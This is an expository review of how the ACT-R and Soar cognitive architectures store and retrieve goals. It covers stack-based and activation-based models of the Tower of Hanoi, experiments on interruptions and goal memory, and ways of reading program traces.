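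The model fires one rule for each new goal and one more to make the move, so the seven moves take 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1 and 2 firings. If every firing takes about the same time, the longest pause should come before move 1 and the next longest before move 5, while moves 2, 4 and 6 should be equally quick. With four disks, the same rules set 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1 new goals before the odd-numbered moves and none before the others. This prediction is fairly specific, because a person who had to search memory for a waiting goal might also hesitate before the even-numbered moves. Experimenters have since timed people on such puzzles to see whether they pause at these points.

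### How Soar's subgoals differ

Johnson compares what the two architectures would do if a model of this puzzle had only the rules for making moves and a rule that recognises the finished tower. ACT-R would quickly select a move and make it, without looking ahead. Soar, with the same knowledge and its default rules, would search ahead depth-first until it found a solution and then carry it out. Soar would create subgoals because the possible moves tie, while ACT-R's stack wouldn't change, because none of the rules pushes a goal onto it.

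ACT-R always picks one of the matching rules, however many match and however close their utilities are. A modeller can make it deliberate by writing rules that recall the possible moves as facts and compare them in a subgoal, but Johnson notes that this amounts to programming Soar's selection mechanism into ACT-R's rules. ACT-R's automatic choice does fit some human data better. People choose among moves with frequencies that reflect the moves' expected utilities. ACT-R reproduces this pattern by adding noise, while the Soar of that time could imitate it only awkwardly.

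The architectures also differ in that ACT-R's record better shows a subgoal's content, while Soar's better shows its cause. The entry "disk 2 to B" in ACT-R's stack shows what the model is trying to do but not why, although a reader can guess from the entry beneath it that disk 2 is blocking disk 3. When a Soar program selects an operator for moving disk 3 to C and can't yet apply it, the new substate records that failure, but it needn't mention disk 2 until a rule proposes moving it. Rules can't falsify Soar's record, whereas ACT-R accepts any goal a rule pushes, even if a mistake in the rule makes that goal pointless.

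Soar and ACT-R differ most when no rule is useful. Soar then adds a subgoal, while the 1998 version of ACT-R removed one. According to Rudin and Duek, ACT-R tried the matching rules in order of expected gain, skipping any that needed a fact the model couldn't retrieve. If no rule had a positive expected gain, ACT-R popped the goal as a failure and returned to the parent goal. The failure could also lower the estimated success rate of the rule that had set the subgoal. But ACT-R didn't build a description of the failed choice for other rules to work on, so nothing like an impasse arose. Laird suggests that an extra buffer for impasses might allow at least one level of reasoning about such failures, but he leaves open whether one level would be enough.

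ACT-R's stack also made it hard for a model to switch goals. Johnson explains that every rule had to match the top goal, so the rules for that goal had complete control, including over when to give it up. If a fire alarm rang during move 3, a model could respond only if one of its rules for moving disks mentioned alarms. Soar's rules can respond to any goal in the hierarchy. Whitehill likewise criticises ACT-R for having a single stack and no theory of how an urgent goal interrupts a less important one.

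### What an inspector could read

This rigidity made a model's goals easier to read, because the model always acted under the goal on top of the stack, and the modeller had usually given that goal a meaningful name. Schellinck's *ACT-R Memory Output Library* (2000) provided functions that write the current goal and the rest of the stack to a file. Calling them at the start of every cycle produces a history of the run. Schellinck warns that the volume of output can be confusing, and suggests using a standard program that prints only the differences between two snapshots.

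The stack also passes the editing test. Suppose someone pauses the Tower of Hanoi model after its first move and changes the goal "disk 2 to B" to "disk 2 to C". The model moves disk 1 out of the way and puts disk 2 on C. Disk 2 then blocks disk 3, so the model has to move disk 2 again. It still finishes the tower using the four rules, but in ten moves instead of seven.

However, a clearly named goal can leave out most of what determines an action. Rudin and Duek reproduce a model of an experiment in which people repeatedly guess which of two buttons is correct. Two rules match the same goal, "make a choice in the experiment". One presses button 1 and the other presses button 2, and both then pop the goal. If button 1 is correct with probability p, the model presses it with probability

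1 / (1 + e^((1 − 2p)G/t))

where t is the amount of noise. To match people's choices in a 1963 study, the modellers set t to 1 and G to 2.86 for participants who received no payment, and to 4.66 for those who earned ten cents per correct guess. When button 1 is correct 70% of the time, these values make the model press it on about 76% and 87% of trials respectively. The goal has the same name in both cases. Someone who reads only the name can't tell which button the model favours, or how much the payment has changed its behaviour.

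When a model learns its own rules, the names may also depend less on the modeller. In Anderson's 1996 account, ACT-R learns rules from worked examples, and instructions that list a sequence of subgoals can help a learner produce such an example. The subgoals in a learned rule may then come from the instructions, which someone still had to write.

The stack's tidy record depended on perfect memory for suspended goals. *Interrupting Problem Solving* describes such goals as always "instantly retrievable without time cost and without error". A three-disk problem hardly tests this assumption. With ten disks, the goal of moving the largest one stays beneath other goals on the stack for the first 256 moves, and the model then returns to it as easily as if it had just set it. ACT-R's developers later replaced the stack with a goal buffer that holds a single item, so a model had to recover its other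 goals by different means.

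## Goals as ordinary memories: why ACT-R gave up the stack

From version 5.0 on, ACT-R models stored suspended goals in the same memory as arithmetic facts. Altmann and Trafton made the fullest argument for treating goals this way. They wanted to explain how people remember unfinished goals without assuming a special store.

### A convenience that became a theory

Altmann and Trafton trace the stack to two confusions in early research on problem solving. The first was between the order of a solver's steps and the memory that supports this order. Researchers studying the order could reasonably assume that a solver would remember the parent goal, and leave the question of how for later. The second was between what a task demands and how a mind meets the demand. Solving a puzzle shows only that a person's mental processes were good enough to solve it. Someone who forgets every subgoal and plans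 again from the board after each move can still solve the Tower of Hanoi.

The assumption of a special goal memory became a problem when psychologists cited it as evidence, as in the study of intended actions that relied partly on ACT*. In another case, Ulrich Mayr and Steven Keele proposed in 2000 that people actively inhibit an old goal when they switch to a new task, and they mentioned that ACT had a mechanism, "goal popping", for clearing goals out of working memory. Altmann and Trafton reply that ACT* never implied that goals were strong enough to need suppressing. The stack doesn't predict this inhibition either, since popping a goal doesn't make it harder to push again soon afterward. They admit that their own model also fails to predict it, because in that model recent goals should be easier to return to.

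ACT-R's developers had doubts too, and in their 1998 book on version 4, Anderson and Christian Lebiere admitted to "not being particularly sanguine" about perfect goal memory. They hadn't stressed the assumption because most of the tasks they modelled had shallow goal structures, which they thought might be a sign that people find deep ones difficult. Altmann and Trafton objected more strongly in an early conference paper. They argued that people remember goals less well and select them in order less precisely than the stack implies, and that maintaining both takes more effort.

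None of this proves that people lack a stack, so the case against one depends on finding something else that brings back the right goal. Altmann and Trafton looked for it in ACT-R by switching off the stack and using only the architecture's existing mechanisms for remembering facts.

### The activation equations

Every item in ACT-R's declarative memory has an activation, which is the sum of a base level that reflects past use and a boost from the current context. The base level is

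B = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−d))

where tⱼ is the number of seconds since the jth use and d is the rate of decay, which modellers nearly always set to 0.5. Each use makes a contribution that shrinks with time, and the contributions add up. According to Anderson and colleagues, the equation came from a study of how often things recur in people's surroundings. It tracks the log odds that an item will come up again, given when it came up before.

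The time needed to retrieve an item with total activation A is

T = F · e^(−A)

where F is a constant that converts activation into seconds. Activation also determines which item the model retrieves when several match its request. Random noise shifts the activations from moment to moment, so the item with the highest average doesn't always win. Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson, in *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, give the probability of retrieving item i as

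P(i) = e^(Aᵢ/s) / (e^(τ/s) + Σₖ e^(Aₖ/s))

Here s is the amount of noise, typically about 0.25, and the sum runs over all the matching items, including i. The threshold τ is the activation below which the model retrieves nothing.

These equations don't mention goals, but they apply to goals as soon as a model stores them as ordinary items. Suppose F is 1 second and there is no boost from context:

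| History of the goal | Activation | Retrieval time |
|---|---|---|
| used once, 4 seconds ago | ln(1/2) = −0.69 | 2 seconds |
| used once, 16 seconds ago | ln(1/4) = −1.39 | 4 seconds |
| used four times, all about 64 seconds ago | ln(4/8) = −0.69 | 2 seconds |

Retrieval takes twice as long when the delay is four times as long. Suppose the model should resume the goal in the last row and has just finished the goal in the first row. Their activations are equal, so the model is equally likely to retrieve either, whereas a stack would have returned the right goal instantly.

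Adding the threshold, which the example leaves out, makes matters worse. Anderson and colleagues found that F was usually close to 0.35 · e^τ across their models. With F at 1 second, the threshold is about 1.05, well above every activation in the table. A model with these settings would usually fail to retrieve any of the three goals without extra activation from the context, and each failed attempt would take about a third of a second.

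### Interference, strengthening and cues

In Altmann and Trafton's model, the system acts on whichever goal is most active when it consults its memory. Old goals fade gradually instead of disappearing once achieved, so they interfere with the current one. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest wrong goal the interference level. Old goals accumulate in ACT-R because version 5.0 automatically adds each completed goal to declarative memory, as Taatgen and colleagues explain.

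A new goal has to become more active than the old ones, and this takes time. The model strengthens a goal by sampling it over and over. Each sample requires two rule firings of 50 milliseconds, so the model can take ten samples per second. If a goal has had n evenly spaced uses over a lifetime of T seconds, the sum in the base-level equation comes to roughly 2n/√T. Altmann and Trafton drop the constant 2, which affects all goals equally, and write the activation as

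m = ln(n/√T)

While the model is strengthening a goal, n and m rise quickly. Once the model turns to other work, n hardly changes but T keeps growing, so the goal starts to fade. Altmann and Trafton consider this fading useful because it forces the system to reconsider periodically what it is doing.

Strengthening a goal for too long is counterproductive, because every current goal later becomes an old one that interferes with its successors. Altmann and Trafton work through a case in which a new goal arises every seven seconds and each gets the same amount of strengthening. If each goal is strengthened for half a second, it drops below the retrieval threshold several seconds before the next one arrives. If each is strengthened for three seconds, it lasts much longer but also interferes with later goals for longer. At a noise level of 0.3, their formula puts a new goal about 0.65 above the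 interference level after 1.5 seconds of strengthening, but only 0.30 above it after 3 seconds. By the choice rule, the model would retrieve the right goal about 90% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. They conclude that one to two seconds is about right at this pace. A model with a stack does not face this trade-off, because pushing one goal never makes another harder to find.

A suspended goal has a different problem. It fades while the model strengthens newer goals, so it can't become the most active again unless noise happens to favour it or something in the context gives it a boost. The full equation for activation includes this boost:

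Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σ Wⱼ · Sⱼᵢ

W is each cue's equal share of attention, and S is the strength of the link from the cue to the item. Anderson and colleagues set S to a constant, often about 2, minus the natural log of the number of items linked to the cue. In the coin toss above, suppose the model attends to two cues and one of them is linked only to the right goal. That goal gets a boost of 0.5 × 2 = 1. With noise at 0.25 and the threshold still left out, the chance of retrieving it rises from 50% to 98%. If the same cue were also linked to the finished goal, both goals would gain about 0.65 and the chance would return to 50%.

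The model can use a cue only if it linked the cue to the goal before suspending the goal, by attending to both at about the same time. Altmann and Trafton suggest that the disks serve as cues in the Tower of Hanoi. To set the goal of moving disk 3 to peg B, a solver has to think about disk 3. When a later move uncovers disk 3, the solver is likely to look at it and so recall the goal. The layout of the puzzle thus provides much of the order that a stack would have guaranteed. The model also tests each new goal by trying to retrieve it from its cue. It keeps strengthening the goal until retrieval succeeds twice in a row, and then moves on.

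Unlike a stack, this arrangement can return the wrong goal. In a four-disk problem, the model should retrieve "disk 3 to B" after its second move. If it instead retrieves "disk 3 to C", perhaps left over from an earlier problem, it will put disk 1 on the wrong peg. It can also retrieve a goal it has already achieved. It correctly moves disk 2 to peg C on move 2, but on move 6 it retrieves the same goal and finds the disk already there, so it needs another rule to detect the mistake and switch to the next larger disk.

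One could object that Altmann and Trafton have replaced a simple general mechanism with a few special rules for looking at disks. They answer that the rules follow from the structure of the task and that the underlying memory processes were already in ACT-R. But they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that people use the disks as cues in this way. They support the model by showing how well it matches the times and errors of people solving the puzzle.

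Anderson and Scott Douglass also did without the stack, in a less radical way. Their 2001 Tower of Hanoi model stored goals as ordinary memories but gave each subgoal a pointer to its parent. The model could forget a goal that had faded too far, but it never confused one goal with another.

### One goal in the buffer

In their 2004 account of version 5.0, Anderson and colleagues describe the new design without arguing against the old one, but the new design has no obvious place for a stack. The modules for vision, memory and hand movement all communicate with the rules through single-item buffers, so a model can attend to one object and recall one fact at a time. A goal store of unlimited depth that never failed would have been an odd exception. The developers also wanted the new version to be easier to interrupt and to fit better with what was known about the brain.

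Salvucci, Kushleyeva and Lee write more directly, in *Toward an ACT-R General Executive for Human Multitasking*, that the stack was "difficult to justify" as psychology, citing Altmann and Trafton. They also point out that the goal buffer in ACT-R 5.0 had no full module behind it. Rules wrote a new goal into the buffer, and the architecture did not keep track of the old one.

Rules therefore had to handle the return to an earlier goal, much as they had always handled setting a subgoal. Anderson and colleagues give an example from their simulation of people learning to identify aircraft on a simplified naval radar display. Three rules fire between one keypress and the next step. One calls for the keypress, one returns to the parent goal and one retrieves the next step from the instructions. This takes 150 milliseconds, the time needed to fire three rules, so retrieval adds no time. The modellers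 had assumed that participants could recall the instructions perfectly and without delay. They acknowledge that this was an idealisation, although the participants had memorised the instructions and made few errors. Removing the stack allowed modellers to predict forgotten goals, but they could still build models in which no goal was forgotten.

Anderson and colleagues weren't sure that a single goal buffer was right either. In a brain-imaging study of the Tower of Hanoi, activity in three regions increased with the number of subgoals people had to set. One of these regions, in the parietal cortex, seemed to hold a picture of the problem. The 2004 paper assigns this picture to an "imaginal" buffer, which it still counts as part of the goal buffer. Later versions of ACT-R separate the two. When a model solves 8x − 5 = 7, the goal buffer might record that it is doing algebra and has reached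 the stage of unwinding the equation, while the imaginal buffer holds the intermediate result 8x = 12. Finding out how far the model has got therefore requires reading both buffers.

Two buffers still don't hold much. Laird observes that this limit makes ACT-R models rely heavily on declarative memory for intermediate results, whereas Soar can keep any number of them in working memory. He adds that people who build practical agents in ACT-R often get around the limit by adding task-specific buffers.

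### Several goals at once

A single goal buffer is awkward for modelling someone who does two things at once, such as steering a car and watching the traffic. Salvucci and colleagues proposed replacing it with a set of goals, each with a time at which it should next run. The most urgent goal goes into the buffer, although noise sometimes puts another first. In their driving model, a goal for steering and speed alternates with one for checking the surroundings. Each runs for 100 to 300 milliseconds and then creates a successor of the same type. The next steering goal is due in half a second if the car is stable and immediately if it isn't. A researcher can therefore once again print a list of the model's goals, with their due times.

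In *Threaded Cognition*, Salvucci and Taatgen propose that several goals can be active at once without a separate supervisor to schedule them. Each active goal produces a thread of processing, and the threads share the mind's resources much as several orders share a kitchen. A cook can boil pasta while fish is baking, but a cake that needs the oven has to wait. Like the cook, the part of ACT-R that fires rules can do only one thing at a time, so if rules for two goals match at once, the goal that has gone longest without attention goes first. Salvucci and Taatgen argue that people can wash dishes and do mental arithmetic together the first time they try, which would be hard to explain if every pair of tasks needed its own supervisor. Other researchers had tried to write a general-purpose supervisor, but had to return to a custom one to match people's behavior in a tracking task.

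Threaded cognition deals with goals that are active at the same time, so it doesn't explain how someone picks up a task again after a long interruption. Salvucci, Taatgen and Borst (2009) describe a theory that combines threaded cognition with Altmann and Trafton's model to cover both cases.

In other models, activation determines which goal is in control. In a 2008 model by Altmann and Wayne Gray, the current goal is simply the most active one, and responses become slower as it fades. *A Model of Distraction using new Architectural Mechanisms to Manage Multiple Goals*, by Taatgen, Katidioti and colleagues, describes a model built in PRIMs, an offshoot of ACT-R in which several goals can be active at once at different strengths. Each goal passes activation to stored instructions that could help achieve it, and the model carries out the most active instruction whose conditions hold, so the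 goals only make some instructions more likely than others. When the model solves equations beside a screen that is playing a video, it sometimes glances at the video between two steps of the algebra. It has goals for reading, transforming, calculating and answering, but none for watching the video, so even a complete and accurate list of its goals wouldn't explain the glance.

### Reading a model that has no list of pending goals

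In standard ACT-R, the goal buffer still shows which goal is directing behaviour now, but a researcher can no longer print only the goals waiting behind it. Printing all of declarative memory will turn up the suspended goals, along with finished and abandoned ones in the same format. Identical goals merge into one item, so "disk 2 to B" may combine uses from several problems, some long over. Finding a goal there shows that the model once had it, but not that the model will return to it.

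Sorting the goals by activation helps only a little. The order changes as time passes and as the model attends to different things, and noise can override it on any attempt. To predict which goal will come back, a reader needs to know when the model used each one, which cues are linked to it and which cues the model will be attending to then. Even with all this, the reader can predict only a probability. A model in the style of Anderson and Douglass is easier to read, because the reader can follow the pointers up from the current goal. The pointers show which goal should come next, but not whether the model will retrieve it.

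Editing a suspended goal has also become less reliable. In the stack version of the Tower of Hanoi model, a change to a waiting goal was certain to affect a later move. In declarative memory, changing "disk 3 to B" to "disk 3 to C" has no effect unless the model retrieves that item. A goal inserted by hand may never take effect, because it has no history of use and no links to any cue. To make the edit work, the researcher would have to invent a history for the goal as well.

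## Experiments on whether people keep goals in a stack

People usually finish a subgoal before going back to the goal it serves. They might do so because the mind stores goals in a stack, or because the task allows no other order. In an example from Altmann and Trafton's 1999 conference paper, someone flying to a conference has to reach the airport before boarding the plane, however well they remember their goals. The Tower of Hanoi also constrains the order of subgoals, so although it is a good test of whether people set subgoals, it is a poor test of how they store them.

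### Pauses before setting goals

Some early evidence came from people thinking aloud. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, quotes a participant in a 1977 study who wanted to move disk 4 to peg 3. Disk 3 was in the way, so it had to go to peg 2. Disk 1 was in the way there, so the participant moved disk 1 to peg 3. The participant stated the goals in the order a model would push them onto a stack. But the remarks don't show whether the participant could still recall the goal for disk 4 a few moves later.

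In 1993, Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere looked for goals in the timing of people's moves. Their participants solved four-disk and five-disk puzzles on a computer, from various starting arrangements so that they couldn't simply memorise a sequence. The results largely matched the stack model's prediction of pauses before the odd-numbered moves. The table sets the number of new goals in a four-disk problem beside the times that Altmann and Trafton reprint from the study:

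| Move | New goals | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 3 | 6.6 |
| 11 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 13 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 1 | 2.0 |
| all even-numbered moves | 0 | 2.0 to 2.5 |

Over the fifteen moves, the correlation between the number of new goals a move needs and the time participants took over it is about 0.92. But they took 3.1 seconds over move 5 and 5.4 over move 13, although both need two new goals. The three longest pauses come before moves 1, 9 and 13, when all the disks still to be placed are in a single pile and the solver has to work out how to move it.

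The design of the study favoured this result. Participants received a hint to move the larger disks to their pegs before concentrating on the smaller ones, which steered them towards nested subgoals. The times come only from trials completed in the fewest possible moves, so they exclude any trial in which someone forgot a goal and made extra moves.

Anderson and colleagues raised the main objection themselves. They thought suitable instructions could more or less guarantee that people would use goal structures, and that a suspicious reader might wonder whether the subgoals simply reflected the puzzle's logic. One remedy was to test people on puzzles with the same logic in a less obvious form. But if people can simulate a stack as soon as they know which steps depend on which, it isn't clear what prediction would distinguish a simulated stack from a real one.

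The brain-imaging evidence has the same limitation. A 2002 study by Jon Fincham and colleagues used the goal events in an ACT-R model to predict brain activity, and found that activity increases with the number of subgoals. This supports the idea that people set goals at roughly the same moments as the model. It is weak evidence about whether people keep those goals in a stack, because a model without a stack could set the same goals at the same moves.

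### Two models that fit the same pauses

Anderson and Lebiere's 1998 stack model accounted for 99% of the variance in the four-disk times and 95% in the five-disk times. Altmann and Trafton's model, which keeps goals in ordinary memory, accounted for the same percentages, so the times alone are not enough to choose between the models.

People may not need a goal to make the quick even-numbered moves, so the speed of these moves may not show that a waiting goal was instantly available, as it would be in a stack. After moving the smallest disk, a solver who doesn't want to move it again has only one legal move left. Without instruction, people quickly learn not to move the smallest disk twice in a row, and Altmann and Trafton built this habit into their model.

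The models explain the long pauses differently. In Altmann and Trafton's model, the solver spends one to two seconds strengthening each goal in a new plan, and has four goals to strengthen at move 1, three at move 9 and two at move 13. Goals in a stack need no strengthening, so Anderson and Lebiere's model includes a separate step at these points that takes 560 milliseconds per disk, a duration they estimated from the data. Altmann and Trafton object that the step produces nothing the rest of the model uses.

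Errors distinguish the two models more clearly. The stack model never makes any, so it always solves the four-disk puzzle in 15 moves and the five-disk puzzle in 31. Participants averaged 19.2 and 53.5. Altmann and Trafton fitted their model to the times, then ran 2,000 simulated trials without changing its settings. It averaged 17.7 and 50.6 moves.

Both averages are within 10% of the human ones, but they include the moves that any solver has to make. Counting only the extra moves is a harder test. With four disks, the model made 2.7 extra moves, about a third fewer than the 4.2 people made. With five disks, it made 19.6 and people made 22.5. People may make errors for reasons other than retrieving the wrong goal, such as misjudging which disk is in the way. Still, the model predicted that the fifth disk would cause far more errors, while the stack model can't predict any errors.

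Altmann and Trafton also tested whether their model needed its memory for goals. They disabled goal retrieval, so the model had to replan from the board whenever its simple heuristics didn't supply a move. For five disks, the variance it explained fell from 95% to 52%. For four disks, its predictions stayed reasonably close, apart from too long a pause before move 5. Someone could therefore solve the four-disk puzzle with hardly any memory for goals and produce much the same pattern of times.

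### What it costs to return to a goal

In 2001, Anderson and Scott Douglass used 15-move Tower of Hanoi problems to test whether people return to a suspended goal as quickly as a stack would. Hodgetts and Jones report in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* that forming and storing goals affected participants' times, but that retrieval mattered most. Participants slowed down when they had to retrieve a goal, especially an older one, and they were more likely to forget older goals. Anderson and Douglass concluded that a separate goal stack, even a fallible one, was unnecessary.

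Hodgetts and Jones ran four experiments of their own, published in 2006, in which they interrupted students at Cardiff University partway through a puzzle. The Tower of London has five coloured disks of equal size, which the solver rearranges on three pegs to match a picture. Participants planned their moves at the start, and on some trials an unrelated task interrupted them halfway through. The measure was how long they took over their next move. In three of the experiments, the results were as follows:

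| Participants | Interruption | Time for next move |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 2.65 seconds |
| | rating one's mood for 6 seconds | about 4.9 seconds |
| | rating one's mood for 18 seconds | about 6.1 seconds |
| 22 (21 analysed) | none | 2.74 seconds |
| | rating one's mood once | 4.09 seconds |
| | one logic question | 5.05 seconds |
| 27 | none | 1.99 seconds |
| | blank screen for 9 seconds | 2.84 seconds |
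| | simple sums for 9 seconds | 5.17 seconds |
| | one harder sum for 9 seconds | 6.80 seconds |

In the first experiment, the extra time rose by half, from about 2.3 seconds after a 6-second interruption to 3.4 seconds after an 18-second one. Even if people keep goals in a stack, they might need some of that time to look at the puzzle again, but this should take about as long after either interruption. Decay in ACT-R would produce an increase of roughly this size. Tripling the length of the interruption multiplies the retrieval time by about 1.7 for a goal used only once, just before the interruption, and by less if the person last thought about the goal earlier.

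In the first two experiments the picture stayed on screen, so participants could have worked out their next move again instead of remembering it. Hodgetts and Jones hid the picture after the planning stage in the other two. In one of these, 24 students did either four simple sums or one harder sum, sometimes in the middle of a puzzle and sometimes between puzzles. The harder sum caused a longer delay than the simple ones only when it came in the middle of a puzzle. This suggests that the extra delay came from keeping a goal in mind rather than from the effort of leaving a hard task. Participants also took longer over the sums themselves when they had an unfinished puzzle to return to. In a stack, by contrast, a waiting goal uses no capacity that other work needs.

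These experiments contradict only part of the stack theory. Interruptions had no reliable effect on accuracy in any of the four, so participants took longer to find their place but generally found it. Hodgetts and Jones thought the puzzles might have been too easy to produce many errors. *Interrupting Problem Solving*, an earlier report of related experiments, found that interruptions caused longer delays when they came early in a problem.

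The results are also hard to explain with the theories that replaced the stack. Four simple sums involve more separate goals than one harder sum, so if competing goals caused the delay, the simple sums should have caused a longer one. Anderson and Douglass's model can't explain the effect either, because it includes decay but no interference between goals. Hodgetts and Jones suggest that a demanding task may use up a limited supply of activation that would otherwise help maintain the suspended goal. Telling participants how long they would be away from the puzzle made no difference to how long they took before leaving it, which doesn't support Altmann and Trafton's 1999 proposal that people prepare more for longer interruptions.

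People seem to remember more when the task gives them a reason to. In *Paying the price works*, Morgan and Patrick (2013) varied the effort needed to look at the target arrangement in a four-disk Tower of Hanoi, aiming to make participants plan more in their heads. When looking required more effort, participants solved the puzzle better and interruptions disrupted them less. A perfect stack would have protected their goals equally well in every condition.

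### Goals out of order

Subtraction gives people more freedom than the Tower of Hanoi, because several orders of steps lead to the right answer. VanLehn, Ball and Kowalski (1989), in *Non-LIFO Execution of Cognitive Procedures*, found that 8 of 26 participants did subtraction in an order that broke the last-in, first-out rule. In 432 − 178, for example, both the units and the tens require borrowing. A stack model that treats each column as a subgoal would finish the units before starting on the tens. A person could instead do all the borrowing first and then write the digits, leaving the units column unfinished while working on the tens.

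Whether this counts as out of order depends on what the person's goals are. If one goal is to do all the borrowing and the next is to write all the digits, the same steps fit a stack. A modeller who can choose the goals freely could make almost any fixed routine fit. Someone who changes the order from one problem to the next is harder to fit. In their discussion of the study, Altmann and Trafton say that the order could vary greatly within one person as well as between people, and that individual strategies explained this better than a uniform stack order. Only a minority broke the last-in, first-out rule, so it looks more like a common habit than a limit on which goals people can work on.

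Even when a task requires this order, people may not need to store it. Altmann and Trafton cite a 1991 analysis by VanLehn and Ball, which found that a solver can often reconstruct the order from the surroundings, much as someone can replan from the board after each move in the Tower of Hanoi.

Everyday mistakes also provide evidence. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, studied postcompletion errors, in which people achieve their main goal and then forget a step that comes after it, as when someone takes the cash from a machine and leaves the card behind. Altmann and Trafton argue that a stack should prevent such errors. For example, making copies is the first goal to go onto the stack, so it should be the last to come off, after the person has collected the original.

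This argument assumes that the main goal stays on the stack until every step is done. A modeller could instead write a rule that removes the goal once the copies are in the tray, and the model would then leave the original behind every time. People forget it only occasionally. Random noise in the choice between rules could reproduce that, but then the noise, rather than the stack, would explain the error.

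Byrne and Bovair modelled the error in an architecture called CAPS, in which a fixed total of activation moves between items in memory. The main goal passes activation to the step of replacing the cap while a driver is filling the tank, but stops once the tank is full. Altmann and Trafton's model implies that people should normally forget the last step, so they have to explain why people usually remember it. They suggest that, with practice, the step before it comes to act as a reminder.

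### How Soar fares

The human studies support the idea that people often break a goal into subgoals and pause while they do it, but not that people have a store that keeps every waiting goal perfectly and without effort. Soar has such a store too. Its goal stack is part of its working memory, and in the version that Altmann and Trafton discuss, items in that memory have no activation, so each is either present or absent. Altmann and Trafton cite a 1999 analysis by Richard Young and Richard Lewis to show that everything on the stack is therefore always immediately available. Soar's ability to drop several goals at once doesn't change this. The delays that Hodgetts and Jones measured are therefore evidence against Soar as a theory of human memory, but not against using it to build agents.

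Some people take subgoals out of order, but according to VanLehn and colleagues, restricting work to the newest goal seems necessary for automatic learning methods such as chunking to work properly. A Soar model could avoid this conflict by treating the columns of a subtraction as choices within one problem space instead of giving each its own substate. Rules could then select the columns in any order, but the list of unfinished columns would be ordinary data, so someone reading the goal stack wouldn't see which columns remained.

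Soar better explains how a goal hierarchy might arise. Ruiz and Newell (1989), in *Tower-noticing triggers strategy-change in the Tower of Hanoi*, studied three people (AS, RN and PD) who thought aloud while solving the five-disk puzzle. All three began with guided trial and error, in which they avoided moving the same disk twice in a row or returning a disk to the peg it had just left. AS and RN each later switched to setting nested subgoals, suddenly and within a single move. PD solved the puzzle without ever adopting this strategy, so solving it does not require a goal hierarchy.

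Unlike the other participants, AS and RN had started to treat a pile of small disks as a tower they could move as a unit. Before they changed strategy, they set eleven subgoals between them. They planned and completed the five that involved moving a two-disk tower, but abandoned the six that involved larger towers and went back to trial and error.

Ruiz and Newell reproduced the change of strategy in Soar. Once their model detects a tower, it proposes moving the bottom disk. The disks above block that move, so Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal, in which the model searches for the disk that is in the way. If that disk can't move either, Soar reaches another impasse. The nested goals come from applying the same small piece of spatial reasoning at each impasse, and nobody had to write the whole strategy into the model.

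The evidence for the model is fairly weak. Ruiz and Newell added the rules for noticing towers by hand, at the points where AS and RN had begun to notice them. They also wrote a few special rules for moves that the model couldn't otherwise explain. They reported a good qualitative fit to two people, but didn't compare the model's timing with those people's timing. The model shows how noticing towers could lead to nested goals, but not why PD never used them.

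In the recordings, AS and RN reasoned through their subgoals when they faced a whole tower and said little about goals in between. This matches the long pauses before moves 1, 9 and 13 in the four-disk times. They may have planned at those points and then followed the layout of the disks for several moves, or they may have been recalling goals without mentioning them.

Johnson compared the two architectures as they stood in 1996 and found that human data favoured ACT-R's way of choosing actions, although ACT-R had trouble with switching goals. How likely people are to pick a move depends on how well it has worked before and, separately, on how close it brings them to the goal. Soar had difficulty reproducing these separate effects. Johnson also found that many of the usual arguments for each design, including some based on the flexibility of human behaviour, did not distinguish between the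 two.

In their 1999 paper, Altmann and Trafton proposed a compromise for both architectures: limit the stack to two items, which would keep it useful for attention and learning but stop modellers from storing a task's goals there. ACT-R's developers went further and removed the stack. Soar's developers never adopted the limit, and the robot arm in Laird's introduction to the current version of Soar works with three nested states.

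## How goal structures were read in practice, and what they left out

A goal store can help people see what a program is doing, even if the store is a poor model of human memory. Modellers routinely inspect goal stores when a program goes wrong. Researchers have also used them to build tools for people who had never written a production rule, such as school pupils and fighter pilots.

### Reading a trace

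A Soar program normally prints one line for each operator it selects and each substate that Soar creates. For the robot arm that has to move a block but has no rule for doing so directly, the trace would begin roughly like this:

```
1: O: O1 (move-block)
2: ==>S: S2 (operator no-change)
3:    O: O2 (pick-up)
4:    ==>S: S3 (operator no-change)
5:       O: O3 (move-above)
```

O stands for an operator and S for a state, and indentation shows depth. Lines 1, 3 and 5 show the operators Soar selects. Lines 2 and 4 show the substates it creates, each with the type of impasse that caused it. Line 5 has no substate below it because a rule can carry out move-above.

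Read from the bottom up, the trace gives a sensible account of the arm's behaviour, in which the arm moves above the block to pick it up and picks it up to move it. The architecture supplied only the words "operator no-change", and the rest comes from the names that a programmer gave the operators. Nothing in the trace shows why the block had to move. If Soar had already learned a rule for carrying out move-block, lines 2 to 5 would not appear.

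ACT-R modellers follow the buffers instead. Suppose a model is solving 8x − 5 = 7. Its buffers might hold the following, with an invented figure of 0.2 seconds for the memory retrieval:

| Time | Event | Goal buffer | Imaginal buffer | Retrieval buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | start | algebra, unwinding | 8x − 5 = 7 | empty |
| 0.05 s | a rule fires and requests the sum of 7 and 5 | algebra, unwinding | 8x − 5 = 7 | empty, memory busy |
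| 0.25 s | memory returns a fact | algebra, unwinding | 8x − 5 = 7 | 7 + 5 = 12 |
| 0.30 s | a rule fires and writes the result | algebra, unwinding | 8x = 12 | empty |

The first row shows the task and the equation. In the second, the model has started retrieving a sum from memory. The sum is needed to remove the −5, but no buffer contains that purpose, so a reader has to find it in the rule that fired. The third row shows the retrieved sum, and the fourth shows the model using it. The goal buffer is the same in all four rows, so anyone who watched only that buffer would miss these steps.

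### Asking the debugger why

A trace shows what a program selected. To find out why, a modeller can use Soar's *preferences* command, which lists the preferences behind a choice and the rule that created each one. In the documentation's water-jug example, there are two candidate operators, both called "fill", one for each jug. The same rule proposed both and marked both as indifferent, and Soar gives each a 50% chance. If Soar then fills the larger jug, there is no further reason for the choice. The trace would print the same "fill" if the program had compared the jugs carefully.

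The command also works on facts. When a user asks about one of the jugs, it prints the name of the rule that put the jug into working memory, in this case the rule that sets up the puzzle. With a more detailed option, it prints the elements that the rule matched. The user can then ask where those elements came from and trace them back to the starting conditions or to something the program perceived.

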